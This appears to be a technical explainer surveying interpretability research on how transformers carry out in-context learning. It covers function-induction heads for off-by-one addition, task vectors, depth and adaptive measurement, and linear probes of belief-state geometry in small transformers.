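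The effect on the total is large. If we scale the five signals so that each has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 5 plus twice the sum of the ten correlations:

5 + 2 × (−2.01 + 0.27) = 1.52

Independent signals would give 5. The sum is therefore much steadier than it would be if each example contributed independently. (This is only a rough guide, because the head may give the examples different weights.)

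The researchers call this self-correction and take it to mean that later examples compensate for errors in earlier ones. The direction of influence is plausible, since attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones but not the reverse. But correlations alone can't establish it, and Hu and colleagues say that the mechanism is unknown. One could test the idea by weakening the signal at the first example and checking whether the signals at later examples strengthen.

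### Off-by-one addition

In off-by-one addition, the examples are wrong in a consistent way:

1 + 1 = 3  
2 + 2 = 5  
3 + 3 =

The expected answer is 7. The task has two steps, ordinary addition and then adding one, and the second is almost certainly rare in the training data. Ye and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them could do the task to some extent. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect when given eight examples.

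To see where the extra "+1" comes from, the researchers used path patching, a version of activation patching in which the copied activations affect only chosen parts of the network. They copied activations from prompts with correct sums into prompts with off-by-one sums and looked for heads that turned the answer from 7 back into 6. They found three groups:

| Group | Layers in Gemma 2 9B (of 42) | Layers in Llama 3 8B (of 32) | Proposed role |
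|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 29–38 | 21–24 | Record at each example's answer that it differs from the expected sum |
| Function-induction heads | 25–39 | 23–26 | Carry "+1" from the examples to the final "=" |
| Consolidation heads | 40–41 | 28–31 | Combine the information into an answer |

The first two groups resemble the pair of heads in an induction circuit, but they transfer an operation instead of a token. Gemma 2 9B has six function-induction heads. Replacing their outputs with their outputs on prompts with correct sums reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

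The model does the ordinary addition first and applies the off-by-one shift later. When Ye and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer, the scores for prompts with correct sums and off-by-one sums began to differ clearly only after layer 25. The largest change came after layer 38, where the strongest function-induction heads are. This is good evidence that the two steps happen at different depths.

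The "+1" itself also arrives in pieces. The researchers added the output of one head at a time to prompts in which the model only had to repeat a digit x, and measured which digits became more likely:

- A head in layer 24 made x less likely.
- A head in layer 28 made x − 1 less likely.
- A head in layer 32 made all digits greater than x more likely.
- A head in layer 39 made x + 1 more likely.

None of these effects fully amounts to "+1", but the combined outputs of nine such heads do. This is the closest match to the post's idea, since several layers each add part of a numerical rule, and a rough constraint ("greater than x") comes before a precise one ("x + 1"). But the parts are changes to the scores of particular digits, not properties like "odd" or "a number", and the researchers didn't test whether the order matters.

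Whether a sum is odd or even may play some role. When Ye and colleagues varied the amount that the examples added to each sum, Gemma 2 9B usually did better with even amounts than with odd ones. Adding an even amount doesn't change whether the ordinary sum is odd or even. The result would make sense if oddness were harder for the model to change than size, but the researchers didn't look for a feature that represents oddness.

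The circuit is incomplete. It accounts for 78.4% of the difference in scores between the two kinds of prompt, and it leaves out the MLPs, although other tests suggested they matter. One of the function-induction heads is in layer 25, before any of the previous-token heads that are supposed to provide its information, so it must get that information elsewhere.

Comparing the two studies shows that a rule doesn't have a fixed layer. In Llama 3 8B, the heads that carry "+1" are in layers 23 and 26 when the model has to apply it to a sum. The heads that carry "add k" directly from the examples are in layers 13 and 15, at least in the instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues included "add 1" among their rules, so the same operation can enter the residual stream about ten layers later when it is the second step of a task.

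### Does "a number" come first?

The available evidence suggests that the model establishes the details of an answer before its general kind. Hu and colleagues suspect that the late heads among their 33 mainly make the output a number, because those heads come too late to interact much with the input. They showed that these heads don't need information about k, but they didn't show what the heads contribute.

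Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated the kind of answer from the choice of answer in classification tasks, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". They looked for two groups of heads in Llama 3 8B: those that make any of the allowed labels more likely, and those that favour the correct label over the others. Disabling the top 3% of the first group reduced the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of the second group reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but the share of allowed labels by only about 10.

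So the two functions are at least partly separate, and the heads that determine the kind of answer were significantly deeper in the network. The method may partly explain this difference in depth, because the researchers identified these deeper heads by how strongly they write in the directions of the labels' unembedding vectors, and late heads tend to affect the output more directly.

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* that consistent formatting of the examples influenced four models more than correct sums did. This is another reason to treat the format of an answer as separate from its value, though it doesn't show which layer handles the format.

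### Hiding the examples partway through

The most direct test of timing uses word tasks. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 15 two-step tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word and capitalising it ("fast → Slow"). They let the model attend to the examples up to a certain layer and blocked that attention in all later layers. If the model learns both steps at the same layer, its answers should go straight from useless to correct as the block starts later.

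Instead, the models went through a stage where they had learned only one step. When the block was at a middle layer, a model would often answer "slow", and when it was later, the model would answer "Slow". This pattern appeared in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A related experiment with longer instructions found that Qwen 2.5 7B picked up output format requirements mainly in layers 17–20 of 28, which also suggests that format is added fairly late.

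To check whether the stream contains a reusable part for each step, the researchers then took a task vector from prompts for a two-step task and tested it on each step separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector from "opposite, then capitalise" recovered 92% of the benefit that examples give on opposites, but only 24% on capitalising. The average over six representative tasks was 66%. The two steps are therefore partly separable, but to different degrees.

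The researchers deliberately chose steps that are easy to tell apart, and acknowledge that the method may work less well for similar ones. None of the tasks involves a numerical rule. Capitalising changes a word's form after the model has chosen the word, whereas "odd" and "about 2x" both describe the same number.

The same method could test the post's proposal on the rule y = 2x + 3. If the model adds size before oddness, blocking attention to the examples at some range of layers should leave answers that are close to 2x + 3 but odd only half the time. But an imprecise version of the whole rule could produce the same pattern. Answers that are nearly always odd but clearly the wrong size would be stronger evidence that oddness is a separate feature.

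## What do small transformers trained on in-context tasks show?

Small transformers trained from scratch often represent the hidden variable behind a prompt, such as the k in "add k", along a line or in a small subspace, which fits the linear representation hypothesis. But what a layer adds to the residual stream can depend non-linearly on what earlier layers computed. In the clearest example, each layer takes one measurement of the prompt, and the results so far determine what the next layer measures.

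### Why train a small model?

When researchers generate the training data themselves, they know the hidden variable behind every prompt, whereas nobody knows for certain which variables Llama 3 8B tracks when it reads pairs of numbers. Researchers can often also calculate what an ideal observer would believe about that hidden variable after each token, and compare the model with that.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) tested small transformers on tasks where the ideal probabilities have an exact formula and memorising the answers is impossible. The models matched those probabilities to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. This shows that they compute the right probabilities, but it doesn't show how they represent them.

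*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined the residual stream of models that had to infer a hidden cause from two observed effects. After the attention block, the evidence moved the residual stream along a single direction. The true belief takes five values, but the position along this direction took only three: positive, negative, and zero when the two observations disagreed. A probe trained to distinguish positive from negative evidence would have been perfectly accurate without revealing this mismatch.

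### Regression weights in the activations

Much of the early work used linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = w · x_i. The weight vector w is new for each prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained a 16-layer transformer on this task. Its predictions were almost the same as those of ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Least squares can proceed in two steps:

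m = y_1 x_1 + y_2 x_2 + … + y_n x_n

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ m

The rows of X are the inputs, and the "moment vector" m is the sum of each input multiplied by its label. If w is (2, 3), the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the labels 2 and 5, so m is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5). Recovering w from m requires a correction for the overlap between the inputs, much like the correction for overlapping write directions described earlier.

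Probes trained on the activations could recover the moment vector from around layer 7 and the weight vector from around layer 12, the order the formula suggests. One-layer models behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, and only models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

A probe with a hidden layer recovered both vectors more accurately than a linear probe did, and Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the model encodes them non-linearly. But a non-linear probe can do some of the computation itself. If the stream contained m and XᵀX in linear form, such a probe could learn to approximate w from them, even if the model had never computed w.

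In Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, the labels depended on the inputs in a more complicated way:

y_i = w · Φ(x_i) + noise

Here Φ is a neural network that stays the same for every prompt, while w changes. A 12-layer transformer could learn Φ during training, so it only had to infer w from the examples.

Linear probes showed this division between layers. Their error on Φ(x_i) fell through the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones, while their error on the best possible prediction fell steadily. In one model, the probes could read Φ(x_i) at the input's position by layer 5 and at the label's position at layer 6, and the prediction started to improve from layer 7. Although Φ(x_i) is a non-linear function of the input, the middle layers represent it linearly. It becomes harder to read in later layers, as many features do in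 language models.

Guo and colleagues tested the upper layers separately by removing the lower layers of a trained model and giving the rest ordinary linear regression problems. They trained a single new transformer layer to convert these problems into a format the upper layers could use. The combination was nearly optimal, although a one-layer transformer alone did no better than a trivial guess. This is good evidence that the upper layers do the regression. Simpler converters worked less well, so the upper layers seem to need their input in a fairly specific format.

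### Moving along a line from "add 1" to "add 10"

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* studies the rule "add k", which has only one dimension, whereas regression weights have many. Two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer were trained on prompts that each contained four examples of such a rule. There were 4, 8 or 16 possible values of k, which were 1, 4, 7 and so on.

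Linear probes could identify k after the second attention block and the answer after the MLP that follows it. The researchers averaged the attention output over 200 prompts for each k and used these averages as task vectors. The vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of k, and one direction explained more than 99.9% of the variance between them.

Moving along the line also changed the rule the model applied. The researchers mixed the vectors for the smallest and largest values of k:

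(1 − β) · t_smallest + β · t_largest

With β = 1/3, for example, mixing "add 1" and "add 10" should give "add 4". The model's top answer usually matched the intended rule, and the intended answer was nearly always in its top three. This is close to Olah's "intensity as scaling", except that the line needn't pass through the origin.

The vectors no longer lay on a line in a harder version with 32 consecutive values of k, on which the models reached only about 90% accuracy. Two directions explained 84% of the variance, and three explained 96%. The vectors formed a small helix, with odd and even values of k on separate arcs. The earlier values of k also alternated between odd and even, but their vectors all lay on one line. So whether a model has a separate direction for parity can depend on the training task. The number of rules and their spacing both changed, so it is unclear which one mattered.

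The researchers also trained models to continue a path of points around a circle with a radius between 1 and 4. The task vectors for different radii lay in order on what the researchers describe as a smooth two-dimensional surface. Two directions explained 97.05%, 96.44% and 93.68% of the variance in models trained on 16, 32 and 64 radii, respectively. Only the radius varies between these vectors, so they trace a curve within the plane defined by those two directions, with separate curves for clockwise and anticlockwise paths.

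When the researchers mixed the vectors for the smallest and largest radii, the model's output had a radius closer to the intended intermediate value than to either original. For rectangles, which have two side lengths, two directions explained 92% of the variance.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found only noisy task vectors in small transformers trained on linear regression, and proposed a training method that encourages clearer ones to form.

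### Adding a task vector to a token vector

A task vector is more useful if it stays the same whatever token the model is reading. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested this with the approximation

stream ≈ average + task vector + token vector

Two of their tasks were to predict the rolls of a biased die and to predict a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In both cases the data came from one of three dice or chains, and the model had to infer which. By the end of a long prompt, the task and the current token together explained at least 92% of the variance in the residual stream.

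But they didn't always add. The table shows how much of the variance explained by task and token came from an interaction between them, meaning that the effect of the task depended on the token:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The difference between the tasks probably explains this. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the last one, but the next state of a chain depends on both the chain and the current state, so the late layers have to write a prediction that combines the two. This interaction shows that a list containing only tasks and tokens is incomplete in the late layers, but as with "a and b" earlier, it doesn't rule out linear features.

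In short prompts, where the task was still uncertain, the residual stream contained a weighted average of the three task vectors. The weights closely followed the probabilities an ideal observer would give each task. This differs from the earlier proposal that each example adds another copy of a vector, because probabilities, unlike log-odds, don't add up from one example to the next.

When Yan and colleagues changed the weights, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. For the Markov chains, the KL divergence from the intended predictions was 0.06, compared with 0.23 without the intervention. Swapping the task vectors for others in the same plane didn't work, so the particular vectors matter as well as the plane.

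Models trained on many tasks could also handle new ones, and the information for the new tasks lay in a subspace nearly perpendicular to that of the original task vectors. Removing the original subspace eliminated most or all of the benefit of context on the main training tasks, but at most 13% of it on new tasks. Removing the other subspace eliminated 85–100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on the main ones.

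The approximation failed for sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets. Where the model had to match a distant bracket, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance.

### Averaging information about pairs

A model can add up evidence from different positions even when it computes that evidence non-linearly. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a two-layer transformer recognises which of its training chains a sequence comes from. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention block averages these vectors:

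φ = (1/n) · [λ(s_0, s_1) + λ(s_1, s_2) + … + λ(s_(n−1), s_n)]

The final MLP then predicts the next state from φ and the current state. Replacing φ with its value from a different chain's sequence made the model's predictions follow the other chain.

The function λ has to be non-linear. The sequences "aaabbb" and "ababab" each have five neighbouring pairs. In both, the first members of the pairs are three a's and two b's, and the second members are two a's and three b's. If λ just added a vector for each member, its average over the pairs would be the same for both sequences, even though "a" is usually followed by "a" in the first and always by "b" in the second. The MLP in the first layer can represent each pair as a unit before the averaging.

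### Choosing the next measurement

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) extends this idea from one round of averaging to many. It compares deep and shallow models that can pass the same total amount of information between positions.

Let z_i be the pair (x_i, y_i). The first layer computes d numbers from each of the N examples and averages them:

φ_1 = (1/N) · Σ_i λ_1(z_i)

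The function λ_1 determines what the layer measures. In the theory, the model appends each result to a running state Φ, and the next layer's measurement can depend on that state:

Φ_ℓ = (φ_1, φ_2, …, φ_ℓ)

φ_(ℓ+1) = (1/N) · Σ_i λ_(ℓ+1)(z_i, Φ_ℓ)

In a deep model, later measurements can depend on the results of earlier ones, while in a one-layer model they are all fixed in advance. After the last layer, an MLP combines the final state with the new input to make a prediction.

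The best choice at each layer follows from the Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning decisions in sequence:

V_ℓ(Φ_ℓ) = min over λ of the average of V_(ℓ+1)(Φ_ℓ, φ)

V_ℓ is the expected error of the final prediction if all remaining choices are optimal, and the average is over the results φ that the measurement λ might give. The equation is usually too hard to solve, but it shows that depth doesn't help when the best next measurement is the same whatever the earlier results were, because one layer could take all the measurements at once.

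Raj and Reddy apply this to regression with y = θ · x + noise, where the coordinates of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. They consider measurements of the form y · W_ℓ · x. Averaging y · x over many examples gives θ, because the coordinates of x are uncorrelated. This is the moment vector again, divided by N. The result at layer ℓ is therefore

φ_ℓ = W_ℓ (θ + ξ)

where ξ is the remaining noise, with variance τ² in each coordinate. Each row of W_ℓ is a direction along which the layer measures θ. Whether it helps to choose these directions one layer at a time depends on the prior, the distribution from which θ comes.

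### Why depth doesn't help with a Gaussian prior

Suppose one coordinate of θ has a Gaussian prior with variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. After the model measures this coordinate, the remaining variance is

4 − 4² / (4 + 1) = 0.8

whether the result was 3 or −1. The result changes the best estimate of the coordinate, but not how uncertain that estimate is. The general formula is

C_after = C_0 − C_0 Aᵀ [A (C_0 + τ² I) Aᵀ]⁻¹ A C_0

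where C_0 is the covariance of the prior and the rows of A are the directions measured so far. The results Φ don't appear in the formula, so they can't affect which direction is best to measure next. The model should simply measure the directions along which θ varies most, and it can do this in one layer.

The same applies to rules of the form y = ax + b, if a and b have Gaussian priors and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of y · x is then a and the average of y is b, so one layer can measure both. In this idealised setting, finding a at one layer and b at another has no advantage.

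### A tree with two levels

Now suppose θ comes from a tree. Each branching point has its own coordinate, and θ is non-zero only at the branching points along one path from the root to a leaf:

θ = κ · (s_1 · e_root + √α · s_2 · e_(s_1) + α · s_3 · e_(s_1 s_2) + …)

Each s is +1 or −1 and gives the turn at that level. The vector e_(s_1) belongs to the branching point reached after the first turn. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes later turns count for less, and κ scales θ to length 1.

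With two levels and α = 0.5, κ is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 and there are four possible vectors:

| s_1 | s_2 | Root | Plus branch | Minus branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
| + | − | 0.82 | −0.58 | 0 |
| − | + | −0.82 | 0 | 0.58 |
| − | − | −0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |

We first consider the case without noise, where each layer takes one measurement. Layer 1 measures the root. If the result is positive, the minus branch must be 0 and all the remaining uncertainty is in the plus branch, so layer 2 should measure the plus branch. If the result is negative, layer 2 should measure the minus branch. Either way, two measurements identify θ exactly.

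A Gaussian prior with the same covariance would leave a variance of 1/6 on both branches, whatever the first result. With the tree, the first result determines which branch has a variance of 1/3 and which has none.

If a one-layer model measures the root and the plus branch, it can't determine s_2 when s_1 is negative. Its average squared error is half of 1/3, or 1/6.

A better fixed plan is to make the second measurement along (0, 1, 1)/√2, which covers both branches at once. The result is 0.41 or −0.41 depending on s_2, whichever branch is in use, so without noise this plan also identifies θ exactly.

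Depth therefore helps on this tree because measurements are noisy. The combined measurement gives a signal of 0.41, while measuring the correct branch gives 0.58. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the combined measurement gets s_2 wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 8% for the adaptive plan, even though the adaptive plan sometimes misreads the root and measures the wrong branch.

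The gap grows with the number of levels. After m turns there are 2^m possible branching points, and a direction spread evenly over all of them weakens the signal by a factor of 2^(m/2). Raj and Reddy used an eight-level tree, α = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They estimate that noise hides the turns after about 2.8 levels for this kind of fixed plan and about 5.6 for the adaptive one. A deep model should therefore start to do better at around three measurements.

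### Swapping the keys

To test the theory, Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of transformer with the same total number of measurements, M:

- a deep model with M layers, each with an MLP and one measurement
- a one-layer model with MLPs and M measurements
- a one-layer model with M measurements and no MLPs

With a Gaussian prior, all three had about the same error, but with the tree, the deep model had the lowest. The one-layer model with MLPs matched the best fixed plan found by numerical search, so the deep model's advantage probably doesn't come just from having more MLPs. But the deep model still did worse than the simple adaptive plan described above, even with longer prompts and larger MLPs.

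The researchers tested directly whether earlier results affect later measurements, because lower error alone doesn't show how the deep model works. In these models, the attention keys determine what a layer measures. The researchers ran an eight-layer model on a "donor" prompt from one leaf of the tree and saved its keys. They then ran the model on a prompt from a different leaf, using the donor's keys from a chosen layer onwards.

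In the two-level tree, suppose the second prompt has the turns (+, −) and the donor has (−, +). The donor's keys make layer 2 measure the minus branch, where the second prompt's θ is 0, so the model gets no information about s_2.

The trained model behaved as predicted. The error was large when the two paths separated near the root and the swap began in an early layer, but it hardly changed when the leaves were close together or the swap began late. If the model followed a fixed plan, the swap would have little or no effect, so these results are strong evidence that it chooses measurements adaptively.

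### What the architecture builds in

Some of this behaviour is part of the design:

- The stream has separate parts for the example and the running state, and no layer changes the example's part.
- The stream is wide enough to keep every measurement.
- Each attention head passes on one number, averaged over all the examples.
- Each layer's MLP reads only the running state, and its output is the matrix that computes the keys.

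The last point means that earlier results can directly control what a layer measures. In an ordinary transformer, an MLP can influence later keys only by adding to the residual stream.

Training determined which directions to measure, how that choice depends on earlier measurements, and how to turn the measurements into a prediction. The architecture makes adaptive measurement possible, but the results for the Gaussian prior show that adapting doesn't always help.

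The researchers also trained more conventional transformers, without a separate running state or MLPs that produce the keys. Depth still helped on the tree with both softmax attention and linear attention (which omits the softmax), although the errors were higher overall. Among these models, they tried the key swap only in the one with linear attention, where it again had the expected effect. The comparison is less strict with softmax because a head can retrieve different information for each query instead of one shared average.

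### One direction, two meanings

In the deep model with the specialised architecture, the running state changes by addition, like an ordinary residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the update is

p_(ℓ+1) = p_ℓ + φ_ℓ · (q_ℓ · p_ℓ) · o_ℓ

where p_ℓ is the state and q_ℓ and o_ℓ are learned vectors. The layer always writes along the same direction o_ℓ, whichever branch it has measured. Results from different layers can therefore sit side by side in the state, although the choice of what to measure depends non-linearly on earlier results.

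In the ideal adaptive plan on the two-level tree, without noise and with the factor q_ℓ · p_ℓ set to 1, the two results are (0.82, 0.58), (0.82, −0.58), (−0.82, 0.58) or (−0.82, −0.58). These four points form a rectangle, so s_1 and s_2 are both linear features, and a linear probe can read either one.

A linear probe cannot read the plus-branch coordinate of θ, whose values at the four points are 0.58, −0.58, 0 and 0. Changing s_2 from plus to minus would have to lower the probe's reading by about 1.15 when s_1 is positive and leave it unchanged when s_1 is negative. The second number in the state is the value of the plus branch in some prompts and the minus branch in others, but it always gives the second turn. The probes of the Othello model had the same problem.

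A failed linear probe for regression weights could therefore mean that the model linearly stores variables other than the weights. This doesn't explain the results of Akyürek and colleagues, because they used Gaussian weights, so there were no branches to choose between.

Steering one linear feature could also destroy the information needed for another. If someone reversed the first result in the state before layer 2, the model would measure the wrong branch and the second result would contain only noise. The theory predicts this, but Raj and Reddy didn't test it, since they swapped keys and didn't edit the state. They also didn't measure the angles between the directions that different layers write to, so we don't know how separate the trained models keep their results.

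## Can a linear representation be spread over several layers?

In one small transformer, researchers could read the model's beliefs about its data source linearly from all layers together, but not from any single layer. In that case, the linear representation hypothesis holds only if it is stated for the whole network rather than for one layer. It is less clear whether the model itself ever combines the information spread across its layers.

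### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a data source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

Mess3 is a source with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a token that depends on the new state. The most likely token is A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. In each state, the most likely token has probability 0.85 and the other two have probability 0.075 each.

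Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the observer updates the belief in three steps:

1. Allow for a possible move. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and the other two become 0.1138 each.
2. Multiply each number by the probability of B in that state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075). This gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085.
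3. Divide by the sum, 0.1632. The new belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

In matrix form, the update from belief η to belief η′ after token x is

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where T^(x) contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the update non-linear, but a network could still store the result linearly.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards one corner. After many tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal. This arrangement is called the belief-state geometry.

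### Mess3: a fractal in the final layer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next Mess3 token. The model never saw the hidden states. They then calculated the exact belief b for every context of up to ten tokens and fitted a linear regression from the activations h:

b ≈ W h + c

The regression found a plane in the final residual stream where the activations closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

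A regression with 64 inputs might find a desired shape by chance, although this was unlikely with 88,572 possible contexts of up to ten tokens. The researchers ran two controls to check. In the first, they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the activations. The regression then mapped every context to the centre of the triangle. In the second, they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data, and it reproduced the fractal on the other 80% with a similar error.

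But an experiment on Mess3 can't show whether a model represents beliefs or only next-token predictions. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 b_1, where b_1 is the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for the other tokens with their corresponding states. A model that stored only its next-token probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

### Random-Random-XOR: no single layer is enough

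The second source, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), repeatedly emits groups of three bits, such as "011" and "110". The first two bits are random, and the third is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The observer also has to work out where each group begins. The source has five hidden states, and an ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs about them.

Many of these beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Suppose the observer knows that the last bit was the first of a group. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But the first bit affects the prediction after that. If the second bit is 1, the third will be the opposite of the first.

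For a transformer trained on RRXOR, the regression failed to recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. It succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers into one long vector.

They also compared the distances between pairs of recovered beliefs with the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and with the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The recovered geometry therefore contains much more than the next-token predictions. However, the comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the regression was trained to output them. The 0.95 is more informative, since the 0.31 largely follows from it and from the way RRXOR works.

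### Two versions of the hypothesis

The single-layer version of the LRH for belief states is

b ≈ W h_ℓ + c

for some layer ℓ. The whole-stack version is

b ≈ W_0 h_0 + W_1 h_1 + … + W_L h_L + c

The second condition is weaker, because anything that can be read from one layer can also be read from all the layers together. The RRXOR result satisfies only this weaker condition, which illustrates why Lee and colleagues want every claim about linearity to specify a location in the model.

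The whole-stack version also implies less about what the model can do with the information. Each block reads the stream only at its own depth, not the joined vector, so no neuron can extract the complete belief with one dot product. The pieces could still be useful separately, because attention heads in different layers can each retrieve what the stream contained at their own depth.

A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one layer could therefore miss the beliefs or find only part of them. Even if testing each layer separately found nothing, the beliefs could still be represented linearly across the layers taken together.

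### Why might the beliefs be spread out?

The last layer may not contain everything that earlier layers wrote, even though the residual stream is a running sum. Later additions can overlap with earlier ones, as "about 2x" did with "odd" in the four-dimensional example.

A regression on the whole stack can avoid this interference by subtracting one layer's stream from the next, which isolates each layer's output. This also recovers any information that later layers erased.

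Shai and colleagues propose a different reason, which is that the model can drop distinctions before the final layer if they don't affect the next token. The model still needs those distinctions to predict later tokens, but attention can retrieve them from earlier layers.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves the related result that a next-token predictor can be perfect even if the vector its output head receives is not a belief state. It uses the term "non-compact" for the representation that Shai and colleagues found. The theorem shows only that such a predictor can exist, not that training will produce one.

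This explains why the beliefs are missing from the final layer, but not why no earlier layer has all of them. The model may never assemble a complete belief in one place because, unlike a recurrent network, it can attend to earlier positions.

Different information may also be easiest to read at different depths. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) reports this for transformers trained on hidden Markov models. The accuracy of reading an earlier token from the activations rose and then fell across the layers, peaking in later layers for more distant tokens. If something similar happens with RRXOR, a layer that is good for reading recent bits may be poor for reading older ones. The regression errors for each layer can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show what each layer added or removed.

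### Could the extra inputs inflate the fit?

Joining four layers gives the regression 256 inputs instead of 64. RRXOR also has far fewer contexts than Mess3, because every third bit is determined by the two before it. There are only 1,046 possible sequences of up to ten bits. With that many contexts, a regression on random labels would reach an average R² of about 0.24 with 256 inputs, compared with 0.06 with 64.

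Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce a near-perfect fit, but it could make the fit from all the layers combined look better than it is. Shai and colleagues reported the shuffle and hold-out controls only for Mess3, which needed them least.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, also joined all the layers of four-layer transformers, using other data sources. As a useful control, they compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same size. The regression fitted the trained networks well and the untrained ones poorly, so having 256 inputs wasn't enough to produce a good fit. One of their sources had only two tokens, so different beliefs could give the same next-token prediction, as in RRXOR. For another source, the later layers were fairly accurate on their own, and all the layers together were more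 accurate.

An untrained network can't rule out a second problem, which is that the regression may finish a computation the model left incomplete. Suppose layer 1 leaves a + b in the stream, and layer 2 replaces it with ReLU(a + b − 1):

| a | b | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | First minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

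The last column is "exactly one of a and b", the XOR of the two bits. The model never computes it, and a linear probe can't recover it from either layer alone, but a regression on both layers recovers it perfectly. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal that the model doesn't compute the XOR, because the regression works just as well on new data.

However, a linear fit to the whole stack isn't inevitable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The fit is therefore evidence about what training produces, though it doesn't show that the trained model forms the complete belief.

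### How attention approximates a belief

The exact update is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) investigates how one-layer transformers handle this mismatch on Mess3.

They found that attention treats each token as independent evidence about the current state and adds up the corrections:

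constrained belief = π + Σ_s (belief given only token s − π)

Here π is the starting belief, which is 1/3 for each state. For the sequence "A B" from the earlier example, the terms are:

- starting belief: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33)
- correction from A, one step back: (0.44, −0.22, −0.22)
- correction from B: (−0.26, 0.52, −0.26)

The sum, or constrained belief, is (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the exact belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The constrained belief still adds up to 1, but its third "probability" is negative, so it lies outside the triangle.

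When A was the latest token, its correction would have been (0.52, −0.26, −0.26). One step later, the correction is 0.85 times as large, because the source may have changed state. In general, each step multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The attention weights in the trained models declined at about this rate. The vectors that attention moved pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each token.

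After attention, the activations therefore formed a fractal, but not the one that exact beliefs would form. The MLP then warped it into the exact belief-state geometry. The formula matched the intermediate fractal closely when a state emitted its favoured token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range. (The numerical example uses 0.85, so it illustrates the formula rather than one of those models.)

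The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is greater than 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token's correction changes sign at every step. One head can't produce this because attention weights are never negative. As predicted, models with one head learned an incomplete geometry, and models with two heads learned the correct one. The two heads moved vectors in opposite directions, so one supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones.

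In these models, the residual stream first contains a sum of separate pieces of evidence. The MLP turns this sum into the exact belief, which a linear regression can read in one place rather than across several layers. Piotrowski and colleagues also examined deeper models and found that later layers refine the first layer's approximation.

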